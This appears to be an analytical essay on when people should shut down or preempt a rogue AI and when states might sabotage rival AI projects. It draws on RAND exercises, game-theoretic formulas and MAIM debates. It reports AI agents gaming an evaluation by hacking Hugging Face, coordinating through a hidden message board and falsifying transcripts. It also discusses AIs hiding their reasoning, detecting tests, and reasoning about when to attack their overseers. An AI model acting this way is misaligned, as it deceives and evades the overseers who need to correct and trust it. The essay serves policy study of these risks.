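*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if all this failed. Michael Vermeer, who also co-wrote RAND's study of AI and extinction, assumes an AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. He doesn't consider local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, or ways to deter or persuade the AI.

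The most destructive option is to explode nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. At full strength, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, which could destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings. Each explosion also produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 warheads and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150, with pauses between explosions for the atmosphere to recover.

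The electromagnetic pulses might cripple the power grid and communications that people needed, while the AI survived on shielded machines. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a preemptive nuclear strike and might retaliate. An attempt to preempt an AI could therefore start a nuclear war between states that had no dispute with each other.

A second option is to shut down the internet, which Vermeer thinks the United States could attempt in three ways:

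- **Routing.** The largest network operators could withdraw the announcements that tell other networks how to reach them. Most of these operators are probably outside the United States, and nearly all of them would have to act together.
- **Domain names.** Twelve organizations, nine of them American, run the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. If all twelve stopped, most lookups would probably fail after a day, as saved copies expired. An AI could simply use the numerical addresses.
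- **Physical connections.** Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchange points and some important undersea cables would disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points, as well as satellites and private links, so some traffic would still get through.

Banks, emergency services, factories and armed forces depend on the internet, so a long shutdown would do serious harm. It would also only contain the AI, so people would still have to find and remove every copy, and coordinate that search without the internet.

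The third option is to release specialised AI against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. People might lose control of either tool. The rogue AI could exploit an off-switch built into the vermin, and tight limits on the hunter might leave it too weak to win. However, the hunter could use whole data centres while the rogue AI scavenged for computing power. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the other options, but highly speculative. Gruetzemacher thinks they would be suited to removing an AI that people had already contained, because the tools can't immediately cut off its power or network connections.

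Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should prepare coordinated local and national responses. Under the rule, each has a high C and a low or unknown s. A pulse or an internet shutdown would make sense only against an enormous threat that people were fairly sure was real.

### The "Robot Insurgency" exercise

In RAND's exercise about a cyberattack by AI agents, players had to respond before they knew what they were facing. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 players acted as the US president's senior national security advisers. Current or former US officials, including seven who had been senior decision-makers, filled 17 of the 50 places. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33.

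In the first turn, a cyberattack has taken over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan |
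| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

If U.S. officials wrongly blamed China for an AI's attack, they would threaten the country whose cooperation they most needed, and the AI would have longer to spread. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its help.

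Players therefore looked for "no-regret" measures that would help regardless of who was responsible. They proposed strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. In every run they also wanted to shut down suspect machines, but doubted that the government could do this selectively. For a measure that works against any attacker, p is the combined probability of all the suspects, so officials can justify it much sooner than a response aimed at a single suspect.

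In the second turn, the players knew that AI agents were responsible and had begun taking over factories. All four groups wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In two runs, players argued over whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines, since they might wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

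RAND designed the exercise to find out what officials would need to know, and Smith and colleagues don't report how many players favoured each choice, so it is poor evidence of how likely a real government is to attack the wrong target. The exercise does show how such a mistake could happen, because players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive and disruptive measures.

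### Too soon or too late

An AI company has commercial reasons to act too late. It bears nearly all the cost of a shutdown, while most of the harm from an attack would fall on other people. In the earlier example, a company that expected to bear only 5 per cent of the harm would pause the AI if the chance of an attack within two weeks were above 10 per cent, instead of 0.5 per cent. It would never delete the AI, because deletion would cost it more than an attack would.

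The company's staff may see the danger sooner than its executives. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026) reported that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked for the tools to slow down. Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), a November Axios report, cited more than two dozen sources who said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and some feared executives would put profit first.

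Both companies disputed that they would simply press on. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Holding back a release costs money, so the report is also evidence that the companies accept some commercial losses for safety. But holding back a release doesn't shut the model down. A model that a company keeps for its own use still runs, often with access to the company's code and research. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and an unreleased model was involved in the Hugging Face breach.

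OpenAI's failure to stop the Hugging Face evaluation after an alert weeks earlier is the clearest case of acting too late. It is only one case, and unnecessary pauses rarely make the news, so the public record probably makes companies look slower than they are. Still, the incentives and the known cases both suggest that, before anyone has been hurt, companies are more likely to shut down a suspected AI too late than too early.

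A society that acts too late against the first dangerous AI could act too drastically against the next, because a disaster could reverse the political pressure. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) cites a poll taken after the summer's incidents in which half of US adults wanted AI development paused. Politicians facing a frightened public would risk more blame for waiting than for shutting down too much. Like the players in RAND's exercise, they might then choose broad measures on weak evidence, at the point when such measures do the most damage and are least effective.

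### Warning levels and concealment

Agreeing in advance on when to act could reduce both mistakes. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues have since proposed a scale based on seven indicators, including deception, self-preservation and unauthorized acquisition of resources:

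| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in ordinary use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment or measurable harm |
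| 5 | Control has failed, correction doesn't work and harm is widespread |

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* about the scale says it should help policymakers decide when to pause, take stock and intervene. The scale suits problems that build up gradually, which is the most likely course according to the *Q&A*. It is less useful against an AI that waits for one good opportunity. Such an AI might cause no incidents in ordinary use until it attacks, and so go from level 1 to level 5 in a day. Level 5 is also a poor trigger for a shutdown, because by then a shutdown may not work.

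*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a US policy proposal from November 2026, would have government agencies set hazard levels for AI models, patterned on the categories used for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used for laboratories. A more dangerous model would need stronger safeguards even if it had never misbehaved, so these levels would support preventive measures. The seven indicators are better suited to preemptive ones. Overseers need both, because the same suspicious act matters more when the model could succeed at what it is attempting.

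If the trigger for a shutdown is published, an AI can also learn from it what to hide. Saklakov argues that a misaligned AI will usually have reason to remove the threat of shutdown, and concealment is an easier way to do that than fighting. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Suppose concealment cuts the share of dangerous systems that a test catches from 90 to 30 per cent. If 1 in 100 systems is dangerous, the chance that a cleared system is dangerous rises from 0.1 to 0.7 per cent. Overseers would see fewer alarms and might conclude that the danger had fallen.

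If a third incident would force a shutdown, a company also has reason to look less carefully for one, or to classify it as an ordinary software fault. The November framework would place independent examiners inside companies. Somani and colleagues recommend protecting whistleblowers and suggest that governments consider mandatory reporting. These measures would make it harder for a company to conceal an incident, but they would help less if the AI deceives the company too.

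If the triggers were secret, overseers could not easily agree on them in advance, and an AI that didn't know what would get it shut down might fear shutdown whatever it did. A better compromise is to publish the triggers but keep the tests secret and varied. Gruetzemacher adds that credible containment plans could deter an AI by making it less sure that a takeover would work.

If a first alarm leads only to a pause, with the weights saved, a safe AI has little reason to hide an odd result and good reason to help investigators explain it. A dangerous AI would still have reason to hide one, so a model's refusal to cooperate would be some evidence that it is dangerous.

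## Attacks by states on rival AI projects

A government may also fear an AI that it cannot shut down because a rival country is building it. The rival might gain a decisive strategic advantage, or it might lose control of the AI and endanger every country. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that even the rival's allies would have reason to fear a loss of control.

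How far a country could dominate its rivals depends on its lead. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a country would not become supreme just by reaching superintelligence (AI that outperforms people in every strategically important field) a week before anyone else. But a lead could widen quickly in an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research without human help. If that made research ten times faster, a country three months ahead could make thirty months' worth of ordinary progress before its rival began to speed up.

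Governments act on what they believe about a project, and those beliefs may be wrong. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Chinese military researchers who treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program as a sign of American state power, although a private company had built it.

Attacking a rival state's AI project would be prevention, because the rival may have no plan to attack anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja call it preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but by Levy's definition that action was prevention too. The motive is the commitment problem that Fearon described. Delaney argues in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that the problem would be unusually severe here, because a country with a decisive strategic advantage could break any treaty without fear of punishment. Delaney thinks a country that alone built superintelligence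 would probably gain such an advantage, but a reader who had investigated the question replied that the chance was below 10 per cent.

Sabotage also becomes less likely to work as the rival project nears completion. The rule for shutting down a suspected AI, p > C/(sH), applies here if p is the chance that the rival would otherwise dominate the attacker, s is the chance that sabotage would stop the project, H is the harm of being dominated, and C is the cost of attacking, including any retaliation. Suppose H is 100 and C is 10. If s is 80 per cent, an attack is worthwhile once p exceeds 12.5 per cent. If s is 20 per cent, p has to exceed 50 per cent. Once s falls below 10 per cent, an attack isn't worthwhile even if the rival is otherwise certain to dominate, and this can happen before the project is finished. A fearful government therefore has reason to attack early, when it knows least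 about whether the rival would dominate it.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that fear of sabotage could keep peace between states. A state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence could expect its rivals to disable the project, so states would be deterred from trying. The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction.

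Rivals would begin with espionage. If a project alarmed them, they could secretly degrade its training runs, then launch cyberattacks on its data centres, and finally destroy the buildings or their power supply. Delaney adds assassinating researchers, tactical nuclear strikes and a nuclear explosion high above the United States, but thinks China would be far less likely to take these steps than to use cyberattacks.

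Hendrycks and his co-authors think states are already approaching this situation and should make it more stable. They want governments to tell one another which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, letting rivals verify what the computers are doing, and not hardening projects so heavily that rivals take it as a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this arrangement would last for some years, until states can agree on something safer.

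MAIM reverses Wohlstetter's advice to protect retaliatory forces from a first strike, because it depends on each side's AI projects remaining exposed to one. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. They say it doesn't depend on retaliation, or even on knowing who carried out the sabotage, because the project stops either way.

Delaney divides the prediction into three premises, with the United States in the lead and China as the rival:

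1. China will expect near-total disempowerment if only the United States develops superintelligence (70 per cent likely).
2. If so, China will attack, and delay American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
3. The United States will then back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives Delaney's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM will work as described. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down.

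### Whether a rival can see how close a project is

Satellites can help a government estimate the size of a data centre, but they can't show which algorithms it is running. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two mistakes that could result. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and attack what turned out to be a national cloud-computing service. It might also miss a new algorithm that needed few chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model developed at considerably lower cost than leading American models.

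Spies inside the companies could learn more. Hendrycks and Khoja think most AI companies' security is lax enough for a capable state to get the information it needs. But a spy who can monitor a project can also steal from it, and the victim may not be able to tell which the spy intends. The most important models may also be the hardest to observe. Delaney expected companies to keep their best systems internal for longer, and Axios's sources said that OpenAI and Anthropic already had models they were keeping internal. Even a well-placed spy could report only what a model does now, and a government would still have to guess how that model's successors would change the balance of power.

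A government might also have too little time to act. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examines what the plan would need to work as deterrence. He thinks an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give it months or years. Suppose a government needs two months to confirm that a recursion has begun. If the recursion takes a year, the government has ten months left to act, but if it takes three weeks, it will be over before the government can confirm it. A government that can't rule out the fast case may attack before it is sure. Its rival can foresee this and may therefore attack first.

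Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a government that had publicly threatened and prepared for sabotage would find it easier to act on a mistaken report.

### Whether sabotage would deter or only delay

A threat of sabotage may not deter a state if complying also means giving up its project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that a state loses about as much by halting a project as by having a rival destroy it.

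The objection can be put as a formula. Let V be the value to a state of winning the race, A the value of complying with its rivals' demands, and c the extra cost of being attacked, beyond losing the project. If sabotage succeeds with probability s, racing is worth (1 − s)V − sc. The threat deters the state only if this is less than A, or

s > (V − A)/(V + c).

If winning is worth 100, sabotage has to be this reliable:

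| Value of complying | Extra cost of being attacked | Chance of success needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 95% |
| 40 | 5 | 57% |
| 0 | 100 | 50% |
| 40 | 100 | 30% |

Rehman and colleagues worry about the case in the first row. Hendrycks and Khoja would in effect move to the second row by threatening only the riskiest methods, especially intelligence recursion, so that a state could comply and still develop AI in other ways. China could also make complying more attractive by offering to slow its own AI development, which Delaney thinks it might do if it were frightened enough to attack. The last two rows show that with harsher punishment, the threat would work even if sabotage were less reliable, but harsher punishment would also be more likely to start a war.

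Analysts disagree widely about how reliable sabotage would be. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that a country could rebuild its data centres, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings that give off too much heat to hide easily underground. They also say rivals could block the supply of chips for months or years.

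Delay alone could be enough if the attacker used the time to catch up. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States when they wrote, so a six-month delay would have erased the American lead if China had kept working. But the United States would be much less willing to back down if China sabotaged American projects while rushing to advance its own.

### Where the line lies

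A nuclear missile launch is obvious, but AI usually improves in small steps. Delaney warns that the United States could keep adding chips and lengthening its training runs without ever giving China a clear moment to respond. Mazarr doubts there will be such a moment, because superintelligence will probably arrive gradually and reach some fields long before others.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation without human help. This is more precise than drawing it at "AGI", which they agree would be useless. But AIs already help with AI research, and an outsider would struggle to tell a company whose AIs do 90 per cent of the work from one whose AIs do all of it.

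They also argue that a vague threat can still work. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. This is weak evidence, since a rival would gain little from blacking out the United States in peacetime, while a country close to superintelligence might gain a great deal by continuing its project. Delaney gives a better reply, that small attacks can show where the line is. China would probably start with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before any missile strike.

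### Whether the threat invites escalation

The leading country can make threats of its own. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore prefer to risk American domination than to risk nuclear retaliation by attacking. The United States might also ignore a real warning, because China has issued many "final warnings" that had few consequences.

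Mazarr repeats the RAND commentary's argument that such threats could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Neither country would know when the other's project had become dangerous, so each would watch the other with near paranoia. The threat also gives countries a reason to work quickly and secretly, since one that finishes its superintelligence before its rivals strike may be able to stop them from striking.

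Hendrycks and Khoja call sabotage self-defence against a bid for total power. They think war would be even more likely if states had no agreed steps short of it. They also think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' models. Agreed steps would probably help two governments that both wanted to avoid war. They would help less in a prisoner's dilemma, which is how RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* first models the United States and China. In that model, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage. The possibility of preemptive strikes makes the situation even less stable.

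*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the assumptions used to justify racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, a country that races should expect its rivals to consider war.

### Restraint

Some proposals from 2026 are meant to make a preventive attack seem unnecessary. Levy's conditions for preventive war include a large, fast and lasting shift in power, and an expectation that the rising side will exploit it. MAIM is meant to prevent the shift, while Patell and Guest consider how the United States could accept the shift but remove the expectation, by showing that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival.

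They point out that a rival has reason to attack only if it believes three things: that AI can produce such an advantage, that the United States will get it, and that the United States will use it to crush its rivals. Suppose China puts the first at 70 per cent, the second at 60 per cent and the third at 50 per cent. The combined chance is 21 per cent, above the 12.5 per cent that justified an attack in the earlier example. The United States could bring it below that level by lowering China's estimate of the third to just under 30 per cent. If China were certain of the first two, its estimate of the third would have to fall below 12.5 per cent. Restraint is therefore much easier to demonstrate while rivals still doubt that the United States could dominate them.

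American promises might not hold, because consequences that would restrain the United States now might seem trivial once it had superintelligence, and its leaders or their aims could change. Paying a large sum to show good faith wouldn't help either, because an aggressive government would pay it too. It would gain more than that sum by keeping its rivals calm until its AI was ready.

Patell and Guest therefore look for penalties that depend on later behaviour. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. But an aggressive United States might seize the chips when it attacked, or might no longer need them.

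Congress could also require the president to consult it before a first strike. The wording would matter. A 2014 bill on war powers covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week, so it might not have covered a quick attack with AI weapons. Developers could train AIs to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, but rivals would have to verify that the developers had no secret model without this rule. Some of these measures could cause alarm, since new rules for AI-designed weapons might suggest that such weapons were close.

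### Riding out an attack

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, but relies more on making the promise safe to keep. Each country would stay close enough to the other in AI that neither feared a sudden shift in power. Each would also disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure so that an attack would achieve little.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also published by RAND, takes a similar approach. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding. The proposed strategy would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it down. Resilience would make a preventive attack on the United States less likely to work. Effective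 countermeasures would reduce the power a rival could gain from better AI, so the United States would have less reason to attack that rival's project.

Both strategies conflict with MAIM, which depends on projects staying visible and vulnerable. Wildeford and Delaney list hardened and concealed projects among the reasons sabotage might fail. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a secretive, heavily protected race would cause panic. But weak security also makes a dangerous model easier to steal, and may make it easier for the model to copy itself elsewhere.

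Such protection is also safer to begin early, before a rival sees much chance of being dominated. In the earlier example, hardening that cut the chance of successful sabotage from 80 to 20 per cent would raise the chance of being dominated at which a rival would attack from 12.5 to 50 per cent. A rival that put that chance at 30 per cent would have good reason to attack while the work was under way, but none once it was finished. If the United States began when the rival still put the chance at 5 per cent, the rival would have no reason to attack even the unprotected project.

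## Where the nuclear comparison fails

Cold War strategists built their models for conflicts between countries, which have armies, territory and governments that can negotiate. The assumptions in those models also suit countries that fear each other's AI projects, but many are doubtful for a conflict between people and an AI. Where an assumption fails, the pressure to strike first may rise for one side and fall for the other.

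### Two unified players

Kent's index and Fearon's bargaining condition both describe two sides that each act as a single decision-maker. Salib and Goldstein think this may be realistic for AIs, because the first AI with broadly human abilities could crowd out investment in others. There might then be millions of copies of one system, all with the same goal.

Copies with the same goal may still fail to coordinate. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues tested this with a small game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026). One player sees either a cat or a dog, and a partner has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. The first player can switch on a light as a signal without losing points, but the two have never agreed what the light means. The safe choice is to give up 5 points to remove a wall so that the partner can see the animal.

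Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean a cat, so two copies of it did well together. It failed when paired with GPT-5.2, which took the light to mean a dog. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy generally made the results worse. Before being told, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time. Afterwards, it removed the wall only about 5 per cent of the time and otherwise switched on the light whichever animal it saw. Teams of identical models also struggled in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026). The best model scored 17.5 per cent for coordination at the hardest level.

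AIs coordinate much better when they can talk to each other. Before the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a hacking test. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a hidden message board. They swapped over 70,000 messages and files there and formed a hierarchy in which one agent assigned jobs to the rest. About 700 joined the attack. Overseers can therefore make AIs less coordinated by closing the communication channels between them. Goldstein cites Schelling's example of a man with six bullets, who can hold off a mob of twenty if its members can't coordinate.

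If AIs aren't united, each has less reason to attack, because an attack by one alone is less likely to succeed. But peace is also harder to arrange, because an agreement with one AI doesn't bind the others. Powell's condition for a completely stable crisis also becomes harder to meet as the number of powers grows.

People are divided too. *From Conflict to Coexistence* points out that the first advanced AI would face particular laboratories, companies and states, each with its own interests. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI could send its source code to governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. An AI with such a host could survive a shutdown at home, so it would have less need to strike quickly, but its overseers would have more reason to act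 before it sent the code.

### Two independent powers

An AI company trains its AI and can retrain it, whereas the United States did not build the Soviet Union and could not edit its leaders' aims. The company also owns all of the AI's working time and earnings, so Salib and Goldstein conclude that a misaligned AI has no time or money to pursue its own goal. Ownership adds to the AI's reasons to strike because it leaves the AI no lawful way to get what it wants.

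Ownership also gives overseers ways to reduce their fear. They can test copies of the AI in thousands of invented situations, read its reasoning and examine its internal workings. No Cold War government could do this to its rival's leaders. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, fear can't build up through rounds of suspicion if both sides know one side's preferences. Reliable inspection of the AI's goals would meet that condition, since the AI presumably already knows its own goals.

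Current inspections of AI are not that reliable. Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced models can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour when they do. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), developers also train AIs on material that describes how people detect malicious behaviour and how they might counter it. The paper recommends studying rogue AI in realistic settings on a computer with no network connection.

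Overseers can also change the game, whereas nuclear models mostly take the payoffs as given. *From Conflict to Coexistence* observes that people, at least at first, write the rules as well as play. They could decide, for example, what happens to an AI that admits its goals differ from theirs.

### Retaliation that hurts

Nuclear deterrence works because a failed first strike leaves the attacker much worse off than if it had waited. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which is mainly about developers racing to build advanced AI, expresses this in a formula. Let V be the value of winning, π the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage the attacker suffers if it doesn't, and I the up-front cost of attacking. If waiting is worth 0, a first strike is worthwhile only when

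V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

With I set at 1, winning has to be worth more than the following amounts:

| Chance that the strike disarms the enemy | D = 1,000 | D = 100 | D = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 112 | 12 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1,002 | 102 | 2 |
| 5% | 19,020 | 1,920 | 20 |

The last column describes an AI that already expects deletion and places no value on what happens afterwards. Failure leaves it no worse off than waiting, so D is 0. Even with a 5 per cent chance of success, it should attack if winning is worth more than 20 times the cost of trying. For a country with the same chance of success that would suffer 100 in retaliation, winning would have to be worth 96 times as much as it would for the AI.

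*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* argues that threats of retaliation can't coerce an uncontrolled AI, partly because such an AI is unlikely to weigh costs in the way deterrence requires. That may be too strong, since an AI that plans has to weigh costs somehow. The better explanation is that people have little left to threaten it with. Salib and Goldstein cite the economist George Stigler's point that someone who already faces execution has no further penalty to fear. An AI that has escaped and acquired its own computers has something to lose again, but people may not be able to reach it.

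Some agents in the Hugging Face incident reasoned similarly. According to Axios, the group recruited agents for experiments that might ruin those agents' chance of passing the test, choosing ones that were near the end of their runs or had already seen forbidden answers. One concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This shows that a model can treat having little to lose as a reason to take risks. It is weaker evidence about an AI facing deletion, because the agent was risking a test result to help the others.

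People also have little reason to fear retaliation, as long as the AI runs only on its owner's computers. Fear of retaliation, the main restraint during the Cold War, would therefore do little to deter either side. Schelling's remedy was to protect each side's ability to strike back, but overseers could hardly give an AI a secure means of harming them. Overseers would instead have to make peace more valuable to the AI.

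### An AI that expects certain removal

Suppose an AI values complete success at 1, being left to run at 0.5, and both failure and removal at 0. If it attacks, it has a 5 per cent chance of complete success. Attacking lowers its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.05 if its overseers would have left it alone, and raises it from 0 to 0.05 if they would have removed it. By Ellsberg's formula, the AI should attack only if it thinks removal is more than 90 per cent likely.

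Now suppose the company replaces every model on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone suspects the model of anything. Even if the overseers stay peaceful, the AI will be gone before it has achieved anything, so peace is worth 0 to it instead of 0.5. Attacking is then better by 0.05 whatever the overseers intend, and the threshold falls to zero. Even if the overseers truthfully told the AI that nobody suspected it, it would have the same reason to attack.

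The overseers' fear is easier to reduce. Suppose they put the chance that the AI will attack at 30 per cent, and would delete it if that chance were above 25 per cent, the threshold in the earlier shutdown example. They first test its intentions with a method that exposes 90 per cent of hostile AIs and clears 95 per cent of harmless ones. If the AI passes, the chance that it is hostile falls to about 4 per cent. The overseers no longer have reason to delete it, and neither side has attacked. If hostile AIs hide their intentions so well that the method exposes only 30 per cent of them, a pass lowers the chance only to 24 per cent, just below the threshold.

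Passing an inspection doesn't help an AI if the company will still replace it on schedule. A hostile AI that expects to fail also has to act before the inspection. Overseers can avoid this by inspecting without notice, preferably while the AI is still too weak to do much. They can also reward passing. If an AI that passed could expect a tenth of what it wanted, its threshold would rise from zero to 50 per cent, provided it believed the offer. The reward would work best for an AI whose goals differ from its overseers' but which has no plan to attack, since it could pass honestly.

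### Forces that can be counted

Kent could list each side's warheads and work out how many would survive a first strike. AI, as Rendall and colleagues put it, "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Without a count, nobody can calculate Kent's index or whether a strike would disarm the other side. The two sides are also less likely to agree on who would win, and Fearon's bargains require that agreement.

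Governments usually knew the size of their own arsenals, but an AI may misjudge its own abilities. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of completing programming tasks before trying them. Every model was overconfident. In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The researchers chose tasks that each model could do about half the time. Even after seeing its failures, every model expected to succeed more than half the time.

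The models' decisions were roughly rational given those estimates, so the poor results came mostly from the estimates. Some models, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, learned to decline more contracts and earned more. But on longer tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along.

An AI that was similarly overconfident about a takeover would attack when its chances were too poor to justify it. If its confidence grew as it worked, it would also be less likely to give up halfway. Programming is only a rough guide to how an AI would judge a takeover, and the newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Barkan and colleagues think models could quickly become better at judging their abilities. AIs would then probably make fewer takeover attempts, but a larger share would succeed because they would avoid the ones likely to fail.

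The effect of secrecy on overseers depends on whether they overestimate or underestimate the AI's abilities. If an AI hides its abilities, they will fear it less and have less reason to shut it down. If they later discover one hidden ability, they may reasonably suspect others, and they could come to fear the AI much more than if it had shown its abilities openly.

### Attacks that people can recognize

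A country under missile attack would probably know it within the hour. Preemption, launch on warning and retaliation all depend on recognizing an attack, or the preparations for one.

Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for six days, and that people at first believed only one or two were involved. The agents were trying to get past a hacking evaluation. The break-in alone could have looked like the start of a takeover, and anyone looking only at the test scores could have missed it.

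The agents also made the incident harder to reconstruct. They found a way to appear to run one command while running another, which altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that investigators examined. Only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. The investigators had so much material that they relied on other AI agents to read it. Axios reports that these agents sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong.

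An AI that can attack unnoticed has more reason to attack, because people will respond later and the attack is more likely to succeed. Overseers who know they may be missing attacks have reason to make their monitoring more sensitive, as in Schelling's model of warning systems, which will cause more false alarms. The AI may also be unable to recognize a strike against it. If it can't tell a temporary pause from the first step of deletion, it may resist both.

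### Similar speeds of decision

American and Soviet leaders thought at about the same speed. Powell's option of backing down and Schelling's emergency negotiations require enough time for each side to notice what the other is doing and respond. Goldstein warns that AIs may decide within nanoseconds and force people to decide quickly too, and people make more mistakes when they hurry.

Greenblatt (2026), whose organization, Redwood Research, took part in the investigation, reports that agents in the Hugging Face incident developed a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, but then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their answers. People had time to stop them, so an AI that decides quickly doesn't always attack quickly. A later system that needed only hours from start to finish would leave overseers with worse options, which are to act earlier on weaker evidence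 or to let automatic systems act for them.

Speed may reduce the pressure on an AI to strike first. An AI that can see a shutdown order an hour before it takes effect, and can attack within that hour, doesn't have to act on suspicion alone. A country that can launch on warning has the same advantage. But overseers can stop a model without telling it, and a model that isn't running can't react. An AI that expected no warning would have to decide earlier whether to attack.

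### A balance that changes slowly

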